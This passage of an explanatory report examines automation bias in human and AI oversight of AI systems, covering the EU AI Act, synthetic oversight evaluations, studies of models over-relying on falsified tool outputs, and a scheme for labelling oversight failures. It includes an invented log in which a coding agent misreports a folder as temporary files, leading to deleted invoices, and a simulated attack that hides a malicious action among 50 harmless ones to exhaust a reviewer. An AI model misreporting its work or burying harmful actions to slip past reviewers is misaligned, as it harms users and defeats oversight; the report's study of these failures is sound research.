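None of the laboratory experiments tested reviewers on a representative sample of an AI system's errors under working conditions. Anthropic's experiment comes closest in some respects, because its testers used a real product and dangerous commands were rare. But the 86% miss rate applies only to similar testers, commands and session lengths. Adding another 10,000 testers would reduce the margin of error but would not make the figure more relevant to a bank or a hospital.

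### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Companies must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, border control and asylum.

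These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as education and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026.

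Automation bias belongs in such a law, because competent people miss errors and wrong advice makes some decisions worse. The evidence that awareness is enough to prevent this is much weaker. Skitka's students followed most wrong directives even though they had been warned that the aid could fail. In the study by Qazi and colleagues, flawed recommendations lowered physicians' scores even though the physicians had been chosen because they were trained to use AI critically. Megalokonomou concludes the same from the teachers: "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong".

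Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that Article 14 should require measures that actually reduce automation bias. They note that the Article places the duty on the company that builds the system, although the organisation that uses it controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload. They think the user organisation's separate duty to train and support overseers can plausibly cover automation bias too. They also warn that builders might satisfy the law by making overseers too suspicious, which would harm the user organisation and the public through wrongful rejections.

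Laux and Ruschemeier say that a single decision will rarely be enough to prove that automation bias occurred, and the experiments help to explain why. Suppose a court asks whether wrong advice more likely than not caused a particular missed error. If wrong advice never prevents a mistake, it caused 10 of every 40 misses in the benefits office, so the chance that it caused a given miss there is 25%. The same calculation gives about 52% for the unmarked cancers that the NHS readers missed and 93% for the events that Skitka's students missed. The court's answer would differ between these cases, so it would need to know the size of the effect in the workplace concerned.

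Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the tool maker's 80% fairness threshold. The employer might still judge the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use neither standard. Whether the reviewer was wrong to accept the list therefore depends on whose standard applies.

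A court also can't rely on how often officials agree with a system. Agudo and colleagues report that officials who use RisCanvi disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't by themselves show that officials defer too much, because "high-risk" needn't mean "more likely than not to reoffend", and an official could reasonably accept the label for someone who never reoffends. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend instead on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and whether time stamps suggest that they decided too quickly.

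The evidence on deciding first is also relevant to a gap in the Act. A system for one of the listed uses can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review, and the company that builds the system decides whether it meets this condition. But in the Pesapane experiment, the AI influenced radiologists who had already completed their assessments, so what a system is meant to do is a poor guide to how it affects its users.

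Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards refer to the current state of research, so that companies have to keep up with new findings on what causes and reduces automation bias. Ideally, someone would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias directly. They doubt that regulators will demand this for every high-risk system, because it would cost too much. Standardised tests could lower the cost.

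## How can the experiments inform synthetic evaluations?

A synthetic evaluation tests oversight on constructed scenarios instead of recorded work. Its builders, often with help from an AI model, write the cases, decide which advice is wrong and set the conditions under which a reviewer sees it. Like experimenters, they know where every error is, so they can calculate a miss rate without asking experts to redo the work. If a language model does the reviewing, they can run thousands of cases in a day.

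An AI model can play three parts in such a test:

- As the adviser, it makes recommendations that someone else has to check. The test measures whether its conduct helps or hinders checking, for example whether it cites the payslip that a benefits decision depends on.
- As the reviewer, it checks the output of a tool or another model, as Anthropic's automated check does for Claude Code's commands.
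- As a stand-in, it acts the part of a human reviewer, and the result serves as a prediction of what people would do.

If a model misses 40% of the planted errors, that figure directly measures the reviewer when the same model will do the reviewing in practice. When the model is only standing in for human reviewers, the figure is informative about them only to the extent that the model makes mistakes where they do, and so far the evidence for that is poor.

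### From variables to settings

Laboratory experiments have tested many conditions that might change how often people miss errors. Each condition can become a setting in a scenario. The table shows how this could work in the benefits office.

| Variable | Setting | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice | 2%, 10% or 30% of recommendations are wrong | Miss rate and false-alarm rate at each share |
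| Timing of the first error | The first wrong recommendation comes at claim 3 or claim 40 | Miss rate on later errors |
| Order of advice and judgement | The recommendation appears before or after the reviewer records a decision | Errors in the final decision |
| Stated confidence | The same recommendation begins "certainly", "probably" or "I'm not sure" | Acceptance of right and of wrong recommendations |
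| Cost of checking | The payslip is on the same screen, or opening it uses up one of ten permitted look-ups | Share of payslips opened, and miss rate |
| Workload | The test claim follows 5 or 50 others, with or without a second task | Miss rate by position in the session |
| Accountability | A supervisor will or won't ask for reasons | Misses and wrongful rejections |
| Feedback | The reviewer does or doesn't learn whether each decision was right | Change in acceptance over the session |

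Eight variables with two levels each give 256 combinations. No laboratory could recruit enough radiologists to test them all, but it could easily run a language model on all of them.

Some settings affect models and people differently. Fifty earlier claims can tire a person but only give a model a longer text to process, and a model told about a supervisor has no job to lose. The timing of errors may also affect models differently. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that models learning from experience made choices that looked human on average, but did so because they gave far more weight to the latest outcomes than people do. A mistake at claim 3 might therefore make a person more careful for the whole session but have no effect on a model by claim 40.

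### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the benefits office plans to have a language model review its AI system's recommendations. The office could show the reviewer the claimant's payslips beside each recommendation, or leave them in a file that the reviewer has to open. It wants to know which arrangement lets fewer errors through.

Staff first write 200 fictitious claims, each with an application form, payslips and a bank statement. Two experts work out the right decision from those documents alone, and staff discard any claim on which the experts disagree. For each remaining claim, staff write one correct recommendation and one wrong one, matched in length, tone and stated confidence. They model the wrong ones on mistakes that experts found in a random sample of the real system's output, such as treating a monthly wage as a weekly one.

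The reviewer then decides every claim three times, once with no recommendation, once with the correct one and once with the wrong one. Each time, the claim comes at the end of a new session, after the same 49 claims with correct recommendations. In the wrong-advice sessions, one recommendation in 50 is wrong, which matches the real system's error frequency of 2%. This design works for a model with no memory of earlier sessions, but people would remember the claim, so its three versions should go to different people.

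Suppose all 200 claims survive the experts' check and the results are as follows.

| Recommendation | Wrong decisions | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 200 = 15% | Unaided baseline |
| Correct | 8 / 200 = 4% | False-alarm rate |
| Wrong | 70 / 200 = 35% | Miss rate |

Wrong advice raises the error rate by 20 percentage points and correct advice lowers it by 11. If those effects stayed the same, advice would improve the reviewer's decisions overall as long as less than about 35% of it was wrong (11 ÷ 31).

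Individual claims are also worth examining. Suppose the reviewer decided 170 claims correctly alone but got 48 of them (28%) wrong after receiving wrong advice. Some of those changes could be due to chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by asking each question three times without the tool and counting the model as right only if at least two answers are correct.

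The office now repeats the wrong-advice sessions with the payslips on screen and changes nothing else. Suppose the misses fall from 70 to 50, because the reviewer catches 26 errors it had missed before and misses six it had caught. If displaying the payslips made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tries. The office must also repeat the correct-advice sessions to see whether the false-alarm rate has risen.

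It is easy to forget to check whether the reviewer received the advice at all. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, gave models X-rays and other scans along with a tool that returned false findings. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned its correct answer in 3 of 15 cases (20%). But it had called the tool in only 8 cases, so the rate among cases where it saw the false finding was 37.5%.

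### Scoring advisers and reviewers

The adviser's score should depend on how well its output equips someone to catch its mistakes. Three things can be scored against the known errors:

- Showing evidence: does the recommendation cite a document that supports it, and would a reader who opened that document discover the error?
- Stating uncertainty: is the adviser less confident when it is wrong than when it is right?
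- Pointing to what needs checking: does it name the fact on which the planted error turns?

The evaluation has to deduct points for needless warnings. Otherwise an adviser that ended every recommendation with "please check all documents" would get full marks for the last item.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores advisers in roughly this way. It tests 25 models on 3,000 simulated user queries. A separate model starts each answer at ten points and deducts some for specified faults. In one set of tests, the user's message contains a false statement that the assistant should correct without being asked. In another, the user wants the assistant to make an important life decision for them.

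A rubric of this kind measures the adviser's conduct but not its effect on users. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, hedged more in Japanese than in English. But bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, which cancelled out the benefit. A test of the model alone would have suggested that people using it in Japanese were safer. An adviser's score therefore needs to be paired with data on how people respond to the same wording.

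Two further tests would reveal problems that scoring single answers misses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. An evaluation could script a user whose replies get shorter and check whether the adviser's warnings disappear. Evaluators could also compare the adviser's reasoning with its final message. Yang and colleagues found cases where a model's reasoning cast doubt on a tool's output, and sometimes included the right answer, but its final message gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

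The basic scores for the reviewer are the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the unaided baseline. Merging them into one number can mislead. In the human experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and participants rejected 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice. The paper's combined score is the share of trials on which someone accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice, so a person who accepted everything would have scored 75%. The score rose from 61.8% with the plainest interface to 66.9% with the most detailed one, but participants had not become better at telling good advice from bad. It rose because they accepted more advice, most of which was right.

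Evaluators should also record the reviewer's decisions instead of asking for its opinion of the adviser. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models' stated trust in algorithms doesn't match their choices about when to rely on them. Human participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) were also inconsistent, rating an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still following its advice on 61% of the final trials.

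A reviewer can also check too much, because a check can add more loss than it prevents. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model decides whether to rely on, test or help an imperfect partner. Chu and Huang specified every probability and loss, so they could calculate the best choice at each step. In one scenario, testing adds a loss of 0.30 and reduces later expected losses by only 0.046, but six of the seven models tested anyway. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of the 32 scenarios where testing one partner before a possible replacement wasn't worthwhile.

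### Do models over-rely on their tools?

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested models as reviewers of computer code. They used pairs of real C and C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. A model read a single function and judged it vulnerable or safe. In most conditions, it also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

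The study had six conditions: no notes, all the true notes, true notes about the code that the fix affected, true notes about other code, a false assurance and a false alarm. For the false assurance, Liu and Gao told the model that a flawed function contained the missing safety check. For the false alarm, they told it that a fixed function lacked a check. In both cases, the model could find the mistake by reading the function. Liu and Gao collected 16,572 judgements across 916 pairs and 11 model configurations.

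True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. False assurances did harm: the model deepseek-chat identified 75% of the flawed functions with true notes about the relevant code, but 64% with false assurances about the same code. The largest drop for any model was 19 points. False alarms did no significant harm to any model, and deepseek-chat correctly cleared more of the fixed functions with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%).

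The 11-point drop compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. Relevant true notes raised this model's detection of flaws by about six points over no notes, although that gain could be due to chance. The harm compared with having no tool may therefore be only about half as large.

Accuracy can also hide over-reliance, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to be pushed further by an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measure how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

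$$A = \big[P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true})\big] - \big[P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true})\big]$$

For deepseek-chat, assurances raised "safe" verdicts by 0.11 and alarms lowered "vulnerable" verdicts by 0.12, so $A$ is 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. Liu and Gao settled on this measure before running seven new models, whose average $A$ was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

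The likely reason is that an alarm prompts a model to look for the missing check, which it then finds, while an assurance makes it less likely to look. In its answers, Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore recognise most of the false assurances but usually didn't check them. Similarly, missing marks misled the NHS mammogram readers, but false marks didn't.

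Deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on new functions when it checked the notes in a separate step and was then shown which claims had failed. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Rewording the prompt was less dependable. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions that Liu and Gao had used to choose the wording, but only from 38% to 45% on others. It is easy to try dozens of prompts, and the best of them will look better than it is when judged on the cases used to choose it. The benefits office should therefore set some benefits claims aside and use them only once, to test the arrangement it has chosen.

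Yang and colleagues found over-reliance in other kinds of work. They altered the results that 14 models received from web searches, from assistant models that summarised documents and from a program that ran calculations. When search results were false but plausible, models gave the false answer 68% of the time. That figure includes questions they couldn't answer without searching, where relying on a search is sensible. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the rate was still 56%. For example, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a false search result. On a smaller set of questions, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, abandoned between 33% and 40% of their correct answers.

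Unlike Liu and Gao, Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify helped with all three tools. This may be because Yang and colleagues' models could search or calculate again before answering, while Liu and Gao's had to check the notes and judge the code in one reply.

### Can a model stand in for a person?

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) is the most direct test. It asked language models the same questions as *Rel-A.I* (2024), an experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves.

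People relied on about 87% of answers that began with strong certainty ("I'm certain it's") and 9% of those that began with doubt ("I'm not sure it's"). The model closest to them, Mistral Small, relied on 43% and 11%, an effect in the right direction but less than half as large. It did worse on the smaller differences between subjects such as mathematics and law, where its estimates were off by 8.3 percentage points on average. Repeating the experiment with new people would have given an error of about 3.5 points, and assuming that the subject made no difference would have given 4.6.

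Wang and Hu tested only open models, far weaker than the best current ones. Newer models may behave more like people, but greater capability doesn't guarantee it. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which replays published experiments with models as participants, reports that neither larger models nor groups of models reliably agreed better with people. A more capable model might even be a worse stand-in for a tired official, because it would catch errors that the official misses.

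Models also tend to produce effects that people do not show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant result from the simulation would be no evidence that people would show the effect.

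The study of medical images by Roy and colleagues suggests that testing a model in place of people could produce a false effect of this kind in research on automation bias. In the experiment that Sánchez cites, the stated source of wrong advice made little difference to physicians. But Claude Opus 5 abandoned a right answer in 10 of 13 cases when the false finding was quoted from a radiologist, and in 1 of 13 when it came from a tool. The tool's finding was also in a different format, so the label may not explain the difference, and the pilot had only 20 questions. Still, a hospital that used this model as a stand-in for physicians would conclude that the source of advice matters a great deal.

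Simulated users can distort even evaluations that don't measure reliance. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer service agent with simulated and real customers. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. With real customers in the United States, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

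The most worrying result for oversight comes from *What Would GPT Click* (2026), which tests how well models predict where people click on a screen. It reports that models tend to choose whatever the wording of the task suggests, so they predict what the designer intended better than what users do. Models can miss errors that large groups of real people make, so an approval screen that confuses people might still pass a test in which models stand in for users.

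### When the answer is already in the question

A developer can make a stand-in match people by setting how often it errs. Suppose a developer programs a simulated radiologist to miss 61% of unmarked cancers, the median for the NHS readers, and runs 100,000 cases. The result will be 61% with a tiny margin of error, but it adds no evidence to the original figure, which came from ten readers.

The circularity is harder to see when the input is a curve. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a person who reviews a coding agent's actions and gets tired. After $\ell$ reviews, the person catches a dangerous action with probability

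$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\; \ell - C)\big)$$

The simulated reviewer's accuracy is 100% for the first $C$ reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. A language model rates the risk of 125 actions. Those rated above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run unreviewed. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that get through. Its last column is calculated from the formula alone, assuming the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the 125.

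| Capacity $C$ | Safest share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is reviewed | Formula alone, everything reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% | 61% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% | 52% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% | 36% |

In Turan's simulation, reviewing every action is less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of them, because routine actions use up the reviewer's attention. This idea is useful, but the simulation is not evidence that it is true of people, because most of the result for full review follows from the miss-rate formula before any action is rated. The same goes for a simulated attack that hides a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If 88% of the harmless actions go to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the malicious one is the 45th review, and the formula gives a miss rate of 0.02 × (45 − 25) = 40%, which is the result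 Turan reports.

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is assumed rather than fitted to human data, and calls for a human study. Anthropic's human testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, a smaller share than Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted.

The order of the actions matters too. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, reviewing everything would always be at least as safe as reviewing only some, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of harmful actions and nobody catches those that run unreviewed.

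Prompts can also determine the result that an evaluation is supposed to measure. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different characters. The "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45, but giving the characters these names amounted to instructing the model to disagree. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models instructed to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases showed strong bias on every problem, including two on which people had shown none. An instruction to "act like an official who trusts the computer too much" would probably produce automation bias in any scenario, however well designed.

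A model's training data may also include accounts of the experiments. If a stand-in follows 65% of wrong directives in a copy of Skitka's flight simulation, it may be reproducing her result from that data.

### Testing the stand-in first

Before using a stand-in to predict anything, evaluators should check whether it reproduces human results that nobody used to build or adjust it. Results published after the model's training are best, because it can't have memorised them. The finding that people followed an assistant they considered unreliable on 61% of trials would be a good test for a model trained before November 2026.

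The targets should include conditions that had no significant effect on people. For example, adding a co-pilot didn't significantly reduce errors among Skitka's students, and holding airline pilots accountable didn't significantly reduce theirs. A stand-in that improves with every remedy would fail to reproduce either result. Evaluators should score the direction and size of each effect separately, and compare the stand-in's error with the error of a repeated human experiment and of a simple guess, as Wang and Hu did.

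Agreement between several models is not a substitute for data from people. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models predict how people in 12 countries answered 60 survey questions. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so they were often wrong in the same way.

If the stand-in does reasonably well, evaluators can correct its remaining errors with a smaller human sample. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. In its simplest form, people and the model review some of the same cases, and the difference between them adjusts the model's result on all cases:

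$$\hat{m} = m_{\text{model, all}} + \left(m_{\text{people, shared}} - m_{\text{model, shared}}\right)$$

Suppose a model standing in for human reviewers misses 50% of 10,000 planted errors. On a random sample of 300 of these errors, people miss 64% and the model misses 52%. The corrected estimate of the human miss rate is 50 + (64 − 52) = 62%. This estimate is more precise than one from the human sample alone only if the model tends to miss the same errors as people. If the 300 human reviews took place in a laboratory, 62% is still an estimate of the laboratory miss rate rather than the field rate.

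Comparisons need less correction than rates, because an error that affects both conditions equally cancels out. If a stand-in is always ten points too careful, the difference between two screen layouts will still be right. But many errors don't cancel. In Zerhoudi's study, the average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points for single countries to 16.6 for differences between two countries. Of the differences that could be judged from the data, 64% were wrong by more than ten points.

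Synthetic evaluations are easier to justify when they test the model that people will use. A company can run the same 200 claims through its adviser after every update and see whether wrong recommendations have become more confident or cite less evidence. It can track a model reviewer's miss rate in the same way. These regression tests, which look for things that have got worse since the last version, work even if the model doesn't resemble a person, but they need realistic errors. The company also has to replace some of the cases regularly so that developers don't end up tuning the model to the test.

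Stand-ins can still help researchers decide which untested conditions to try on people. Researchers who can afford five human experiments could simulate all 256 combinations in the benefits office and choose those where the predicted miss rate changes most, or where different models disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that a prediction is right. When Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of comparisons on which the models disagreed most, 55% of the remaining ones with a clear verdict were still wrong by more than ten points.

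## How should a failure of human oversight be labelled?

Suppose four officials in the benefits office each approve a wrong recommendation from the AI system. The first never opened the claimant's payslips. The second opened them but mistook a monthly wage for a weekly one, a mistake this official also often makes without the system. The third had only a forged payslip to check against. The fourth spotted the error, but only a manager can overturn a recommendation and no manager was on duty.

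All four approvals count towards the miss rate, but only the first looks like automation bias, and even that official might have got the claim wrong without a recommendation. The cases also need different remedies. Putting payslips on the same screen might help the first official but not the fourth, who needs the authority to say no. An office that labelled all four cases "automation bias" would probably give everyone the same training about trusting computers.

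### Six questions

A labeller can separate these cases by answering six questions about one decision by one person.

| Question | Answer | Label or next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the AI system's output wrong? | No | No AI error |
| 2. Could the reviewer have found out in time? | No | Uncheckable error |
| 3. Did the reviewer look at evidence that could reveal the error? | No | Note "unchecked" and go to question 5 |
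| 4. Did the reviewer see evidence against the output and accept it anyway? | Yes | Note "discounted" and go to question 5 |
| | No | Note "not recognised" and go to question 5 |
| 5. Would the reviewer probably have made the error without the AI's output? | Yes | Error expected anyway |
| 6. Was the reviewer free to refuse? | No | Constrained approval |
| | Yes | Automation bias if "unchecked" or "discounted"; misled check if "not recognised" |

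An answer that the table doesn't list leads to the next question. If the records don't contain enough information to answer a question, the label is "insufficient evidence" with the question's number. The number helps identify which records are missing. If half of an office's cases get this label at question 3, the office needs software that records which documents officials open.

A misled check is a reviewer's check that the AI's output distorted. A radiologist might study a mammogram and still overlook a cancer because the AI's marks drew their attention elsewhere. The AI's advice caused this error, but the definition of automation bias doesn't cover it because the radiologist did check.

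Question 3 is about what Dissanayake and colleagues call behavioural oversight, not perceived oversight, so how confident reviewers felt is poor evidence for answering it. For question 6, the labeller has to check more than whether the screen had a "reject" button. For example, hotline workers in Allegheny County could drop a case marked mandatory only with a supervisor's approval.

### Errors that would have happened anyway

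Question 5 is the hardest because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision for the first time both with and without advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a way to estimate the answer for a group of people.

Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. An AI copilot listened to every conversation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor could see these suggestions in 140 consultations, chosen at random, and they were hidden in the other 120.

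The copilot's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57%). It was wrong in 47 of the consultations where it was hidden, and their first diagnosis matched it in 19 (40%). In those 19 consultations, the doctors made the same mistake as the copilot without seeing its suggestion, perhaps because the symptoms pointed to the same wrong disease.

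If doctors who saw the suggestion would otherwise have matched it at the hidden rate, the number of matches attributable to the advice is

$$29 - 51 \times \frac{19}{47} \approx 29 - 21 = 8$$

So about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway. The estimate that the suggestions caused the other eight is very uncertain. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the suggestions raised matching by 17 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8, P = 0.09). Over 51 consultations, that interval is consistent with the suggestions causing anywhere from none to about 19 of the matches.

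The trial's other totals offer some evidence that the wrong advice did harm. By subtraction, doctors' first diagnosis was right in about 6 of the 51 consultations with a visible wrong suggestion (12%) and 14 of the 47 with a hidden one (30%). The share who gave some other wrong diagnosis was about 30% in both groups, so the visible suggestions seem to have replaced right answers, not just other wrong ones. Seeing correct suggestions helped. Doctors matched 82% of them when they were visible and 64% when they were hidden, so seeing the copilot's suggestion raised agreement with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

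Cusacovich and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with the copilot's maker, deliberately chose difficult cases, which probably increased the share of errors that doctors would have made anyway. The comparison is also imperfect because the copilot's suggestions depended on the conversation, and doctors who could see its prompts may have asked different questions.

Even if the estimate of eight is exactly right, nobody can tell which eight cases it counts, so it is better to attach the estimate to the whole group and label each case "insufficient evidence (question 5)".

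The benefits office could measure its own baseline by hiding the AI's recommendation on a random tenth of claims. But with 200 AI errors in 10,000 claims, only about 20 would fall in that tenth, so a useful baseline would take several batches of 10,000.

### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Some researchers would keep words such as "complacency" out of the labels altogether. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that complacency is a folk model, an everyday explanation presented as a scientific one. They make three charges against it:

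- It substitutes one label for another. "The official was complacent" may tell us no more than "the official didn't check".
- Nothing could prove it false. If an official who checks 90% of payslips misses an error in the other 10%, someone can always say that the official was complacent at that moment.
- People stretch it to situations it was never meant to describe.

They propose describing what people do, and giving less weight to uncertain inferences about their state of mind.

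Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rejected a wider version of this criticism in 2008. They argued that situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust are all falsifiable and help to predict how people perform with complex systems. Their defence did not cover complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey defended complacency in a 2010 review by linking it to attention, but *The danger of losing situation awareness* cites their model as an example of circular reasoning, in which a loss of awareness explains the error and the error is the only evidence of that loss.

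The objection applies to many accident reports but not to the better experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) compared automation of constant and varying reliability, and found that people caught fewer failures when reliability was constant. The experiment could have found the opposite. Complacency can also be measured when no error occurs, for example by counting how many payslips an official opens. Someone labelling a single incident usually has only the error to go on, so the six questions cover looking, seeing and refusing, but not complacency.

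Alberdi and colleagues argue that the label "over-reliance" can misidentify the cause of an error and so lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose a clinic can recall only a limited number of women for further tests. Readers who expect the computer to prompt some recalls may start to demand stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman whose mammogram the computer has not marked. They then miss a borderline cancer that they would have acted on before, even though they searched the whole image.

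A manager who blames over-reliance might require readers to record a provisional decision before they see the computer's marks. That could help readers who stop searching too early, but it may do nothing for those who have raised their threshold. The extra step also takes time, which could further shorten a hurried reader's search.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reported on the grounding in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

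About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for drift from wind and current. The autopilot didn't detect the change. By the next evening, the ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

Question 1 is easy because the output was clearly wrong, but question 2 is a closer call. The GPS receiver, in the chart room behind the main console, gave a one-second series of chirps and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. The bridge also had a loud alarm for position errors, but it compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both now used the same speed and heading data, so the two positions matched and the alarm stayed silent. However, the ship had a working Loran-C receiver, which found the ship's position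 from radio stations on land. It showed the right position at the grounding site, so the officers could have known.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required. In a log, this would look like diligent checking, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the chart was bound to agree with the electronic map. Beyond this, the labels differ from person to person.

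| Decision | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The chief officer took a radar target for the first buoy of the shipping lane | He said he had compared GPS with Loran-C twice and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. | Insufficient evidence (question 3) |
| The second officer sailed on without finding the second buoy | Lookouts reported unexpected lights, then blue and white water ahead. He took no action. | Automation bias (discounted) |
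| The captain accepted that the ship was on course | He asked about both buoys. The second officer said he had seen the second one, which was untrue. | Misled check |

The second officer's testimony is the best evidence of automation bias. He said he had reported the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to show it. Answering question 5 still requires judgement, since no experiment shows how often officers without GPS would have gone aground there. But without GPS he would have had to rely on Loran-C, buoys and lights, all of which could have revealed the error. He was also free to take over, and he switched to manual steering when the ship suddenly veered a few minutes before it grounded.

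The label for the captain's failure needs a note, because both the GPS and a colleague's false report misled him. He had made one check that didn't depend on the GPS, but he didn't ask for a comparison with Loran-C.

A label alone leaves out much of what the NTSB found. Its statement of probable cause lists the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act, but also the company's poor training and faults in the equipment and procedures. For example, the installer never connected the GPS receiver to an external alarm. A labeller should record such conditions beside the label. Otherwise, the cruise line might replace the second officer and leave the alarm unconnected.

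### One approval by a developer

Here is an invented log from a coding agent.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | A developer asks the agent to free up space on a server. |
| 14:03:41 | The agent reports that a folder called "old" holds only temporary files. |
| 14:03:42 | A permission prompt shows the command to delete the folder, with a link to its contents. |
| 14:03:45 | The developer approves the command. The link remains unopened. |
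| 14:31:00 | A colleague reports that the folder held the only copy of last year's invoices. |

The agent was wrong, and opening the link would have shown the developer the invoices. The developer responded in three seconds without opening it. That suggests the label "unchecked", unless the developer had already looked at the folder in another window that the log doesn't cover. The developer could also have refused without asking anyone.

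The log doesn't contain enough information to answer question 5, because a developer working alone might also have deleted a folder called "old" without opening it. The label is therefore "insufficient evidence (question 5)", although many people would call this a textbook case of automation bias.

The company could find out more by showing the same prompt to 40 similar developers in a test, leaving out the agent's claim about temporary files for half of them. If 12 of the 20 who saw the claim approved the deletion, and 3 of the 20 who didn't see it also approved, the claim would account for about 9 of the 12 approvals. "Probable automation bias" would then be a fair label for the original case.

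Small changes to the log would change the label. If the prompt had contained no link and the developer had lacked access to the folder, this would be an uncheckable error. If the developer had opened the list and scrolled past the invoices, it could be a misled check.

### Judging with hindsight

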